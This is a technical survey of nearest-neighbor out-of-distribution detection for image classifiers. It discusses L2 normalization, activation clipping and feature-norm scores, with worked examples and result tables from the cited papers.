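# Feature normalization and activation clipping in nearest-neighbor outlier detection

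## How nearest-neighbor outlier detection works

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. An image classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even if none fits. A dog-breed classifier will return a breed for a photograph of a teapot, sometimes with high confidence. Sun (2023), in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, mentions more serious cases, such as a medical system that encounters a disease absent from its training data or a self-driving car that encounters an unknown object on the road. In such cases, the system should flag the input as unfamiliar instead of guessing.

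A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Inputs on one side count as in-distribution (ID), meaning that they belong to the kind of data the network was trained on, and inputs on the other side count as out-of-distribution (OOD). For image classifiers, the distinction usually concerns classes rather than image quality. For example, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts a blurry photograph of a dog as ID for a classifier that has a class for dogs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses an early score that is still a common baseline. The score is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class, and a low score makes the input suspect. But networks often give high probabilities to inputs unlike any in their training data, so later methods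 use the activations inside the network.

### Feature vectors

A deep classifier passes an image through a series of layers. The penultimate layer outputs a list of numbers h = (h₁, …, hₘ), called the feature vector, in which each entry is the activation of one unit. In ResNet-50, the convolutional network used for most of the results below, the feature vector has 2,048 entries. The final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class, which gives one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

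Before the feature vector leaves the penultimate layer, the network applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting activations are never negative (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021, *ReAct*), and they stay non-negative when ResNet-50 averages them over the positions in the image. Each activation therefore has a lower bound of zero but no upper bound, so it can stray far from its usual value only by increasing. Because no component is negative, all feature vectors lie in the same corner of the 2,048-dimensional space, and the angle between any two of them is at most 90 degrees.

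Every feature vector has a length and a direction. The length, or feature norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, and dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 with the same direction.

### Two ways to train the network

The positions of the feature vectors depend on the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy depends on the feature vectors only through the logits and has no term for the distance between the features of different images. The feature vectors of one class can therefore fall on the correct side of the boundaries between classes without forming a tight cluster.

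Supervised contrastive training (SupCon), which Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced, works on pairs of images directly. It makes two randomly altered copies of each image in a batch, and the network turns each copy into a vector of length one. A small extra network then maps that vector to a shorter one, z, again of length one. For a given z and another example p of the same class, the loss is

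−log [ exp(z·p/τ) / Σₐ exp(z·a/τ) ],

where the sum runs over all other examples in the batch and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss averages this over all the same-class examples p. It falls when z·p rises, which pulls the class together, and when z·a falls for examples of other classes, which pushes them away. Between vectors of length one, the product z·p is the cosine of the angle between them, so this loss concerns directions only. After training, the engineers discard the small extra network, freeze the rest, and fit an ordinary linear classifier on top with cross-entropy.

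Features of this kind should help a method that measures distances between images, because training arranged the images by distance (more precisely, by angle).

### The algorithm

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known nearest-neighbor detector, usually abbreviated k-NN. It needs a trained network and its training images, but no further training.

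1. Run every training image through the network once and collect the feature vectors. These make up the feature bank.
2. Divide every vector in the bank by its own length: z = h/‖h‖. Do the same with the feature vector of each test image.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from the test vector to every vector in the bank, sort the distances, and take the k-th smallest. This is the k-NN distance, rₖ.
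4. Accept the image as ID if rₖ is below a threshold, and flag it as OOD otherwise. To set the threshold, compute rₖ for a collection of ID images and pick the value below which 95% of them fall.

Setting the threshold in the last step requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs, which matters because nobody can list in advance what a deployed system will meet. The normalization in step 2 gives every vector length one, so the Euclidean distance between two vectors depends only on the angle between them. Some later papers therefore compute a cosine distance directly, as *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) does for its k-NN baseline.

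The distance rₖ is the radius of the smallest ball around the test vector that contains k vectors from the bank. A small rₖ indicates a familiar input because it means that training images are dense in that region. Sun and colleagues estimate this density with a standard formula, k/(c·n·rₖᵐ⁻¹), where n is the size of the bank, c is a constant, and the exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length one lie on the surface of a sphere. They prove that thresholding rₖ gives the same decisions as the optimal classifier built on that estimate, provided that OOD inputs spread evenly over the regions where ID data are rare.

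That is a strong assumption, since real unfamiliar images tend to cluster. The density estimate is also less reliable than the theorem might suggest. The cited convergence rate contains the term (k/n)^(1/(m−1)), which should shrink toward zero but is still above 0.99 with the paper's ImageNet settings. The theory is probably best read as a reason to try the method, while the case for using it rests on experiments.

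ImageNet-1k contains about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For this dataset, Sun and colleagues chose k = 1000 from ten candidates between 1 and 5,000. Each class has roughly 1,200 images, so even the thousandth-nearest neighbor of an ordinary ID image in a compact class can belong to the same class.

A bank of 1.2 million vectors with 2,048 entries each takes about ten gigabytes, but nearly all of it can be discarded with little change in the error rate. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the bank, about twelve images per class, and reduced k to 10 to match. The error rate went from 54.68% to 54.32% on a cross-entropy network and from 38.47% to 39.18% on a SupCon network. The time per image on the cross-entropy network dropped from 10.31 to 7.04 milliseconds, the same as for a score that uses no bank. The method therefore seems to depend on the broad layout of the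 classes and very little on any particular training image.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Those error rates are FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and random guessing scores 95%.

Suppose that of twenty ID images, ten have a k-NN distance of 0.40, nine have 0.60, and one has 0.85. Four OOD images have distances of 0.50, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.90. A threshold at 0.60 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images, which is 95%. It also accepts one of the four OOD images, the one at 0.50, so FPR95 is 25%.

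The other common measure, AUROC, uses no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input gets a more ID-like score than a randomly chosen OOD input, so random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The example has 20 × 4 = 80 pairs of one ID and one OOD image, and the ID image has the smaller distance in 68 of them, so AUROC is 68/80 = 85%.

FPR95 can change much more than AUROC. If one ID image's score rises from 0.60 to 0.82, the threshold has to rise to 0.82 to accept nineteen ID images, and three of the four OOD images are then accepted too. FPR95 rises to 75%, while AUROC falls only to 82.5%. FPR95 is very sensitive to the few ID images that look least typical, so a large change in it need not mean that the two groups as a whole have moved much.

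FPR95 generally depends on which class a paper treats as "positive", so values from different papers may not be comparable. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under either choice.

### Two rival scores

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines an energy score that uses only the classifier's outputs. The score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Training with cross-entropy tends to make it high for in-distribution inputs, so a low score indicates an unfamiliar input.

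*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis distance to outlier detection. This is the distance from a feature vector to the mean of the closest class, scaled by the spread of the features in each direction. Using it means assuming that each class is a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape, whereas k-NN requires no assumption about shape.

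### The first ImageNet results

Sun and colleagues tested their detector on four sets of images that Huang and Li (2021) assembled in *MOS* as OOD data for ImageNet. The iNaturalist set has 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species. The SUN and Places sets each have 10,000 images of scenes from 50 categories, nearly all of them landscapes or water, such as forests, icebergs, swamps, and rice paddies. The Textures set has 5,640 close views of patterns. The table gives FPR95 in percent for ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1k.

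| Score | Training | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | cross-entropy | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 |
| Mahalanobis | cross-entropy | 97.00 | 98.50 | 98.40 | 55.80 | 87.43 |
| k-NN | cross-entropy | 59.77 | 68.88 | 78.15 | 10.90 | 54.68 |
| Mahalanobis (SSD+) | SupCon | 57.16 | 78.23 | 81.19 | 36.37 | 63.24 |
| k-NN | SupCon | 30.18 | 48.99 | 59.15 | 15.55 | 38.47 |

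k-NN does much better than Mahalanobis distance on both networks. Its lead over the energy score is much smaller than the averages suggest. On the cross-entropy network, that lead comes entirely from Textures, and the energy score does better on the other three sets by about nine points on average. The energy score also has the higher average AUROC there (86.17% against 84.37%).

The large drop, from 54.68% to 38.47%, came from changing the training while keeping the same detector. Sun and colleagues report an 18-point lead over the best earlier method, but they compare k-NN on a SupCon network with a score computed on a cross-entropy network. They give no energy score for the SupCon network, so their results don't show how much of that lead comes from k-NN.

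The test sets also contain objects from ImageNet's own classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets and found such objects in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of Textures and 2.5% of iNaturalist. Some of the overlap is built into the categories, since Places has hayfields and ImageNet has a class for hay. SUN was not in their survey, but it includes the hayfields, cornfields and oceans that they single out in Places. A detector that rejected every truly unfamiliar Places image, and accepted 95% of those with an ImageNet object in them, would still have an FPR95 of about 57%. The absolute figures for the scene sets therefore mean little. Comparisons between methods on the same images are safer, though Bitterwolf and colleagues found that contamination can shrink the gaps between detectors and penalize the better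 ones.

Newer benchmarks separate "near" OOD images, which are hard for detectors to distinguish from ImageNet images, from "far" ones. On the sets that Zhang and colleagues selected, *OODD* (2025) reports a k-NN AUROC of 90.18% for far images but only 71.10% for near ones. The ranking of methods has also changed. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 detectors, including k-NN, on eight networks and a very hard set of near-OOD images. Scores from the Mahalanobis family ranked first on six of the eight networks, each time with a version that first rescales the feature vectors to length one.

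The 2022 k-NN method uses L2 normalization, which divides a feature vector h by its length ‖h‖ so that only the direction remains. Sun and colleagues found this step indispensable, as FPR95 on the SupCon network was 61.05 points higher without it. They also tried activation clipping, which Sun, Guo and Li had introduced a year earlier under the name ReAct for scores based on the classifier's output. Clipping replaces every activation above a threshold c with c, so that hᵢ becomes min(hᵢ, c). It lowered the average FPR95 for k-NN on the SupCon network from 38.47% to 26.45%. Normalization changes only the length of a feature vector, whereas clipping shortens it and nearly always turns it away from the units with the highest activations.

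## What normalization does to nearest-neighbor distances

The Euclidean distance between two feature vectors depends on both their difference in length and their difference in direction. Separating the two algebraically explains how an unfamiliar image can be closer to the training data than a familiar one.

### The length term and the angle term

Let u be the feature vector of a test image, v a vector in the feature bank, and θ the angle between them. The standard expansion of the squared distance, which *Scalable Solution for Approximate Nearest Subspace Search* (2016) also starts from, is

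‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v.

The product u·v equals ‖u‖‖v‖cos θ. Adding and subtracting 2‖u‖‖v‖ then gives

‖u − v‖² = (‖u‖ − ‖v‖)² + 2‖u‖‖v‖(1 − cos θ).

The first part is the length term, which is zero when the two vectors are equally long. The second is the angle term, which is zero when they point the same way. The angle term still depends on length, because it multiplies 1 − cos θ by the product of the two lengths. For example, the distance between two vectors at a 30° angle is 5.2 if both have length 10 and 20.7 if both have length 40.

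Suppose a bank vector has length 20. An ID test vector has length 40 and lies at 30° to it, while an OOD test vector has length 10 and lies at 60°.

| Test vector | Length | Angle | Length term | Angle term | Raw distance | Normalized distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 40 | 30° | 400 | 214 | 24.8 | 0.52 |
| OOD | 10 | 60° | 100 | 200 | 17.3 | 1.00 |

The raw distances are in the wrong order, with the ID vector farther away than the OOD vector. Most of the difference comes from the length term, but the angle term is also slightly larger for the ID vector, even though its angle is half as wide. Even at 90°, the widest angle that non-negative activations allow, the OOD vector's distance would be √(10² + 20²) = 22.4, which is still less than the ID vector's 24.8.

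A real bank has many vectors, so a long ID vector will probably have neighbors about as long as itself. The difference in length then adds almost nothing to the distance, but the ID vector can still be farther from its nearest neighbor than the OOD vector is. With a neighbor of length 40 at 30°, the ID vector's distance is 20.7, compared with 17.3 for the OOD vector. The OOD vector can also have short neighbors, and its distance to a bank vector of length 10 at 60° would be only 10.

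When a vector and its neighbor are equally long, the raw distance is the length times the normalized distance. So if the ID vector's normalized distance is 1/k of the outlier's, normalization flips their order when the ID vector is more than k times as long as the outlier. In the example, the ID vector is four times as long and its normalized distance is about half as large, so its raw distance is about twice as large.

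Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested the effect of length directly, though with the Mahalanobis distance instead of k-NN. They rescaled the feature vectors of OOD images, changing their lengths but not their directions. Lengthening the vectors improved detection, and shortening them made it worse.

### What remains after normalization

Dividing both vectors by their lengths sets ‖u‖ = ‖v‖ = 1. The length term vanishes, the factor in front of the angular gap becomes 2, and the distance is

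d = √(2 − 2 cos θ).

When activations are non-negative, the cosine lies between 0 and 1, so d ranges from 0 for identical directions to √2 (about 1.41) for vectors at right angles.

Both the test vector and the bank vectors need to be divided by their lengths. If only the bank vectors had length one, a test vector of length 40 would be between 39 and 40.01 away from each of them, and the detector would measure little except the test vector's length.

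Because d falls whenever the cosine rises, the k-th nearest vector by normalized distance is also the k-th most similar by cosine. With matching thresholds, the two scores therefore give identical decisions. *OODD* uses this equivalence to replace the distance search with a matrix multiplication. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, computing its scores took about 10 seconds, compared with 30 for ordinary k-NN. A smaller feature bank may account for part of the speedup.

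According to *nSimplex Zen* (2023), writers use "cosine distance" for 1 − cos θ, for the angle itself, and for the Euclidean distance between normalized vectors. All three put pairs of vectors in the same order, so the choice doesn't affect how a detector ranks inputs if its score is based on the k-th neighbor alone. It can affect the ranking if the detector averages over several neighbors, because the three quantities grow at different rates. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark of OOD detectors for networks that predict the properties of materials, averages the normalized Euclidean distance over the nearest 20 or 50 training examples. Sun and colleagues compared the k-th distance with the average of the first k on ImageNet and found about the same error rate.

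Normalization can also be partial. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide each vector by a power of its length, ‖z‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 normalizes it fully. With β = 1/2, the distances in the example above become 3.3 for the ID vector and 4.0 for the OOD vector, so the OOD vector is already farther away, as it should be.

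### How much normalization changed on ImageNet

Sun and colleagues compared k-NN with and without normalization on their SupCon ResNet-50. They published the results as a bar chart and wrote that normalization improved FPR95 "drastically by 61.05%", a figure Sun repeats in the later thesis. Neither text has a table of the error rates without normalization, so the FPR95 without normalization has to be calculated.

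The 61.05% reduction is probably in percentage points, not a relative change. Sun and colleagues describe the drop from 63.24% to 38.47% as an improvement of 24.77%, which is the difference in points, and elsewhere they mark a relative reduction with the word "relatively". The average FPR95 on this network was 38.47% with normalization, so without it the average was 38.47 + 61.05 = 99.52% if the reduction is in points, or 38.47/(1 − 0.6105) = 98.8% if it is relative. Both values are worse than the 95% that random guessing would give.

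An FPR95 of 99.5% means that only about 0.5% of OOD images had a distance above the threshold, compared with 5% of ID images, so an ID image was about ten times as likely as an OOD image to exceed it. A random score would give an FPR95 near 95%. The raw distance therefore carried information about whether an image was ID or OOD, but at this threshold it ranked them in the wrong order.

Without normalization, the detector failed on all four test sets. An average FPR95 of 99.52% requires at least 98.08% on each set, because no set can exceed 100%. (Under the relative reading, the minimum is 95.1%.) With normalization, the same detector wrongly accepted only 15.55% of the images in Textures, one of the four sets.

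However, a few ID images with very large distances could have pushed the threshold above the distances of nearly all the OOD images, even if most ID images stayed close to the bank. An AUROC without normalization would have shown how far the reversal extends, but Sun and colleagues don't report one.

Their histograms suggest that the problem affected more than a few images. The first shows longer feature vectors for ID images than for OOD images, a pattern they also cite from earlier work. The second shows that ID images can have large raw k-NN distances, which, they write, contradicts the hope that ID images would have the smaller distances. The third shows that normalization largely corrects this, as the decomposition predicts when ID vectors are long enough. The histograms do not separate the length term from the angle term, so it is unclear which contributed more to the problem. Sun and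 colleagues also don't say whether they chose a new k for the raw features, and a better k might have lowered the 99.5% somewhat.

### Why the result may not be typical

The ablation covers only one network, and its training makes raw distance look especially bad. The SupCon loss depends only on the directions of the feature vectors, so it doesn't reward the network for giving similar images vectors of similar length.

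Müller and Hein's results are consistent with this. On a SupCon ResNet-50, normalization lowered the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis detector from 95.5% to 44.5%. That 51-point gain is much larger than the average of 7.6 points over their 44 networks, so the 61-point gain for k-NN is probably also near the top of the range.

On some networks, the raw distance may not rank inputs backwards. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) measured the features of a ResNet-18 with standard training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Abrahao first subtracted the overall mean from every feature vector. This shifts all the vectors equally, so the raw distances don't change and the decomposition still applies. The table gives the average length relative to ID training images and the average cosine with the closest class mean. The last two columns apply the decomposition to these averages, using a reference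 vector of length 1 in the direction of the class mean.

| Images | Relative length | Cosine | Raw distance | Share of squared distance from angle term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID (training) | 1.00 | 0.958 | 0.29 | 100% |
| Near OOD | 0.836 | 0.719 | 0.70 | 95% |
| Far OOD | 0.761 | 0.699 | 0.72 | 89% |

The OOD vectors are shorter here too, but only by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. The difference in direction easily outweighs that, so the raw distances are in the right order. This calculation uses group averages rather than a run of the detector, and individual images will vary around those averages. Still, it shows that shorter OOD vectors cause a reversal only when the gap in length is large compared with the gap in direction.

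### What the optimality theorem proves

Sun and colleagues' optimality theorem is about normalized features, but its argument doesn't explain why normalization works.

They model the test data as a mixture in which a fraction ε of the inputs is OOD and the rest is ID. Let p_in(z) and p_out(z) be the densities of the two groups at a point z. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input at z is ID equals

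(1 − ε)p_in(z) / [(1 − ε)p_in(z) + ε p_out(z)].

The optimal classifier accepts the input if this probability is at least some chosen level β. Using the rule requires both densities.

Sun and colleagues use the k-NN density estimate k/(c·n·rₖᵐ⁻¹) for p_in. This is the fraction k/n of bank vectors inside the ball around z, divided by the size of the patch of sphere the ball covers.

For p_out they have no data, so they set it to zero where ID inputs are dense and to a constant c₀ everywhere else. The probability of being ID then depends only on the estimate of p_in, which falls as rₖ grows. Accepting inputs with a probability of at least β is therefore the same as accepting inputs with

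rₖᵐ⁻¹ ≤ (1 − β)(1 − ε)k / (β·ε·c·n·c₀).

Taking the (m − 1)-th root gives a fixed threshold on rₖ, which is what the detector uses. If half of the inputs are OOD and β = 1/2, the rule is to accept an input where the estimated ID density is at least c₀.

The equivalence that Sun and colleagues prove is correct, but it depends almost entirely on one assumption, which makes the result weaker than it sounds. They place the border of the OOD region exactly where the estimated ID density falls to the classifier's rejection threshold, so every OOD input in their model lies where the detector will flag it.

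The density estimate is also very sensitive to small changes in distance. ResNet-50 has m = 2048, so the exponent is 2,047, and a 1% increase in distance lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 700 million. This doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on which distance is larger, but it makes the density values hard to trust.

Sun and colleagues rely on *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) for the claim that the estimate approaches the true density. In d dimensions, Zhao and Lai bound the average error by a constant times (k/n)^(1/d) + k^(−1/2). For k = 1000, the second term is about 0.03. With d = 2,047, the first term falls to one half only when n is 2²⁰⁴⁷ times as large as k, a factor with 617 digits. Real features probably vary in far fewer than 2,047 independent directions, which would reduce the n required, but the theorem does not use that fact.

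Zhao and Lai's bound also requires the density to stay above some positive minimum wherever data can occur. They explain that the estimate becomes inaccurate in the tail of a distribution, where data are rare. Outlier detectors are used to classify points in these sparse regions, but the ball there must be large to reach k neighbors, so the estimate describes the average density of a wide region and may be far from the density at its center.

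### Why the theorem does not favor normalized features

The more basic limitation is that Sun and colleagues start from vectors that already lie on the sphere and do not compare them with the original vectors. Their argument works almost unchanged for raw features if we replace the surface of the sphere with ordinary space and the exponent m − 1 with m. A threshold on the raw distance is then optimal in the same sense, even though the raw distance did worse than chance in their own experiment.

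Other theory of nearest-neighbor detection doesn't require normalization either. *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo, 2019) proves guarantees for ordinary Euclidean space. These hold for almost any distribution of anomalies, provided that the anomalies lie in a separate region from the normal data, that there is some degree of separation between the two groups, and that the normal data thin out toward the edge of their region. Whether raw or normalized features come closer to meeting these conditions is an empirical question.

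The assumption about OOD inputs does help explain why the raw distance failed. If OOD vectors were spread evenly through a ball in 2,048 dimensions, nearly all of them would be long, because almost all of the ball's volume lies near its surface. Only 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸ of the volume lies within half the radius. In Sun and colleagues' histograms, the real OOD vectors are shorter than the ID vectors, so for raw features the assumption is wrong in a way that hurts the detector badly. On the sphere all vectors have the same length, so this error can't arise, although the assumption may still be wrong about directions.

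Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this dependence on the choice of features is a general problem. Density is the amount of data per unit volume, and a change of coordinates stretches some volumes and shrinks others. In one of their examples, the density of a three-dimensional Gaussian is highest at the center in ordinary coordinates, but zero there when the same points are described by their distance from the center and two angles. They prove that a suitable reversible change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the points by density while keeping all the information about them. L2 normalization, by contrast, is not reversible, because it discards each feature vector's length.

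Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density-based detection needs explicit prior knowledge, for example about how anomalies are distributed. Normalizing features for k-NN adds one such prior assumption, that the feature vectors of unfamiliar images differ from those of familiar ones mainly in direction.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) similarly argues that the appropriate distance measure depends on the features training has produced. Euclidean distance is appropriate if differences in length are meaningful, and cosine similarity if only direction matters. Cosine similarity fits SupCon features well, but the case is less clear for a network trained with cross-entropy. Its logits depend on the length of the feature vector as well as its direction, since doubling the vector doubles every logit, apart from the bias terms. Normalization might therefore discard useful information.

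## What the length of a feature vector reveals

Normalization discards the length of a feature vector, which may indicate whether an image is familiar. In Sun and colleagues' histograms, ID images have longer vectors than OOD images. If that pattern is dependable, the feature norm is itself an OOD score, and a detector can flag images with short vectors. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) trace this use of the norm to a 2018 paper by Dhamija, Günther and Boult. Face-recognition researchers later used the norm to reject people whom a system had not learned to identify.

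### Why familiar images tend to have longer vectors

One explanation starts from the logits. Apart from the bias term, the logit for class c is the dot product of the feature vector h with that class's weight vector w_c:

w_c·h = ‖w_c‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_c.

Lengthening the feature vector h widens every gap between logits. Suppose a classifier has two classes and the correct class's logit is 2 higher than the other's. The correct class then has a probability of 88%, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.13. Doubling h widens the gap to 4, which raises the probability to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.02. Once the network classifies a training image correctly, further training can keep lowering the loss by lengthening that image's feature vector. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give this as one reason for large norms.

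This explains why training images get long vectors, but not why other images get shorter ones, because the network could lengthen every vector at once by scaling up its weights. Park and colleagues also found that the overall norm can fall during training while the gap between ID and OOD images remains. They saw this in a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

A second explanation is that an unfamiliar image lacks many of the patterns the network has learned. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a unit's activation after ReLU indicates that such a pattern is present, so an unfamiliar image should produce smaller activations. This explains a gap more directly but doesn't guarantee one, because unrecognizable or adversarially altered images can also activate the filters, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

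Park and colleagues counted the nonzero activations and found fewer for in-distribution (ID) images than for out-of-distribution ones. An unfamiliar image seems to activate more units than a familiar one, but more weakly.

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, offer a geometric explanation based on neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues long after the network has fitted its training images. The feature vectors of each class converge toward their class mean. Measured from the overall mean of the features, the class means become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible, and each class's weight vector aligns with its class mean. Liu and Qin argue that this arrangement needs room, which pushes ID features away from the origin, and that OOD features get no similar push.

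The second half of that argument is plausible, but the first is weaker than it looks. The arrangement fixes the angles between the class means and makes their lengths equal, but it doesn't determine what that length is. Those lengths are also measured from the overall mean of the features, whereas the norm is measured from the origin.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that the features of OOD images concentrate around a common center. They scored each image by its distance from that center instead of from the origin. If OOD features cluster away from the origin, this distance could detect OOD images even where the norm does not.

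### The norm as a classifier's confidence

Park and colleagues give the most precise account of why the norm works. They use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute activations, instead of the Euclidean length. After ReLU, this equals the sum of the activations, ‖a‖₁ = Σ aᵢ, because none are negative.

Their argument is easiest to follow in the last hidden layer, although they extend it to earlier ones. The logit for class k is a weighted sum of the activations. If we replace every positive weight by +1 and every other weight by −1, we get a cruder classifier, which Park and colleagues call a hidden classifier. Its logit for class k is

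ψₖ = (sum of activations with positive weights) − (sum of activations with negative weights).

The L1 norm adds the two sums instead of subtracting them, so

‖a‖₁ = ψₖ + 2 × (sum of activations with negative weights).

If every unit that counts against class k outputs zero, the last term is zero and the norm equals the hidden classifier's logit for that class. Park and colleagues prove that training moves the network toward this state for labeled images if it aligns each activation pattern closely enough with the weights of the correct class. The norm is then the hidden classifier's largest logit, a standard measure of confidence. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the difference between the norm and that logit shrank during training.

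For example, suppose the weights for one class have signs (+, +, −, −) and those for a second class have the opposite signs. A familiar image with activations (5, 3, 0, 0) has a norm of 8 and a hidden logit of 8 for the first class. An unfamiliar image with activations (2, 1, 2, 1) has a norm of 6, but both of its hidden logits are 0. The norm ranks these two images correctly. But if the second image's activations were twice as large, its norm would be 12, higher than the familiar image's, and its hidden logits would still be 0. The theory therefore depends on unfamiliar images having weak activations as well as low confidence, and training does not ensure that.

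The theory doesn't require meaningful class labels, and Park and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different labels. The norm separated OOD images from the training images even when the labels were random, but not when every image had the same label. With random labels, the separation did not extend to new ID images. It did so only when images with the same label were related, either as members of one class or as altered copies of one photograph. A network that only memorizes its training set can therefore produce a norm gap that is useless in practice.

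### The negative-aware norm

The L1 norm registers how strongly units respond but not how many stay silent. Park and colleagues add this information by dividing by ‖a‖₀, the number of nonzero activations:

‖a‖_NAN = ‖a‖₁ / ‖a‖₀.

They call the result the negative-aware norm, or NAN. After ReLU, it is the average activation of the units that are active at all.

They tested it on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with supervised contrastive learning. The table gives FPR95 in percent, and the last column gives the average AUROC.

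| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 20.98 | 47.05 | 51.15 | 39.31 | 39.62 | 90.42 |
| k-NN | 38.25 | 58.19 | 61.80 | 19.29 | 44.38 | 90.27 |
| NAN | 15.86 | 29.81 | 37.21 | 43.46 | 31.59 | 92.32 |

NAN has the lowest average error and needs no feature bank or tuning. It is weaker than k-NN on Textures, where it wrongly accepts more than twice as many images. Sun and colleagues did not report the energy score for their SupCon network. Here it does slightly better than k-NN on average, so much of their 18-point lead probably came from the training.

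Without the division, the L1 norm does little better than guessing on ImageNet, with an average AUROC of 57.99% and an FPR95 of 95.22%. It works much better on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC is 92.40%, compared with 94.90% for NAN.

The near-failure on ImageNet may seem to conflict with Sun and colleagues' histograms for a similar SupCon network because the histograms show the Euclidean norm. Unlike the L1 norm, the Euclidean norm is larger when the same total activation is concentrated in fewer units. For example, four activations of 5 and sixteen activations of 1.25 both have an L1 norm of 20, but the Euclidean norm is 10 in the first case and 5 in the second. NAN also differs, at 5 and 1.25. If ID images have fewer but stronger activations, their Euclidean norms can be larger than those of OOD images even though their L1 norms are about the same.

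NAN also helps when combined with a distance. Park and colleagues divided the k-NN distance by NAN, so that a high average activation makes an image look more familiar. This lowered k-NN's average FPR95 on ImageNet from 44.38% to 29.26%, slightly below NAN alone. On CIFAR-10, where k-NN was already better than NAN, the combination lowered k-NN's FPR95 from 27.0% to 25.1%.

### Training on directions and scoring with lengths

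Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) had already used the norm alongside cosine similarity in *CSI*. Their detector also includes a classifier that predicts how far an image has been rotated, so its results don't isolate the contribution of the norm. For a test with one CIFAR-10 class as ID data and the other nine as OOD data, Park and colleagues list an average AUROC of 94.3% for CSI and 93.7% for NAN, which they applied to a network with simpler contrastive training.

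Another approach is to change the training to make the norm gap large. Regmi and colleagues normalize each feature vector and multiply it by 10 before the final layer, both during training and when the network classifies an image. To decide whether an image is ID or OOD, they skip the normalization and pass the original vector, multiplied by 10, to the final layer. They then apply an ordinary score, such as the highest class probability or the energy score. The table shows the average norms in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

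| Training | ID norm | OOD norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
| Normalized logits (LogitNorm) | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| Normalized features (T2FNorm) | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |

The vectors of ID images have a length close to 1 even before normalization, so multiplying them by 10 gives nearly the length that the final layer received in training. OOD vectors are about a sixth as long, so their logits are correspondingly smaller and their class probabilities more even.

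FPR95, averaged over nine OOD sets, fell from 53.4% to 19.7% with the highest class probability as the score. Classification accuracy stayed about the same (94.79% before, 94.94% after). When Regmi and colleagues also normalized the vectors at scoring time, FPR95 rose back to 48.66%, so most of the improvement depended on the vectors' length. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, FPR95 fell less, from 78.9% to 68.2%.

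These results count against the first explanation of the norm gap. If the network normalizes its features before computing the loss, lengthening a vector can't lower the loss. Under that explanation, normalization should have removed the gap, but the ratio rose from 1.13 to 6.01. Regmi and colleagues attribute the gap to OOD images failing to activate the features that the network learned for ID images. This fits the result better, though it doesn't explain why ID vectors settle near length 1, since the loss is the same at any length.

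Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, also train on normalized features. An earlier version of their paper, *Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization* (2023), reports that a feature vector's length before normalization is then a good proxy for the network's uncertainty, and a much poorer one without this training. After 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 came within two AUROC points of several leading methods. They limit the claim to "some models and datasets".

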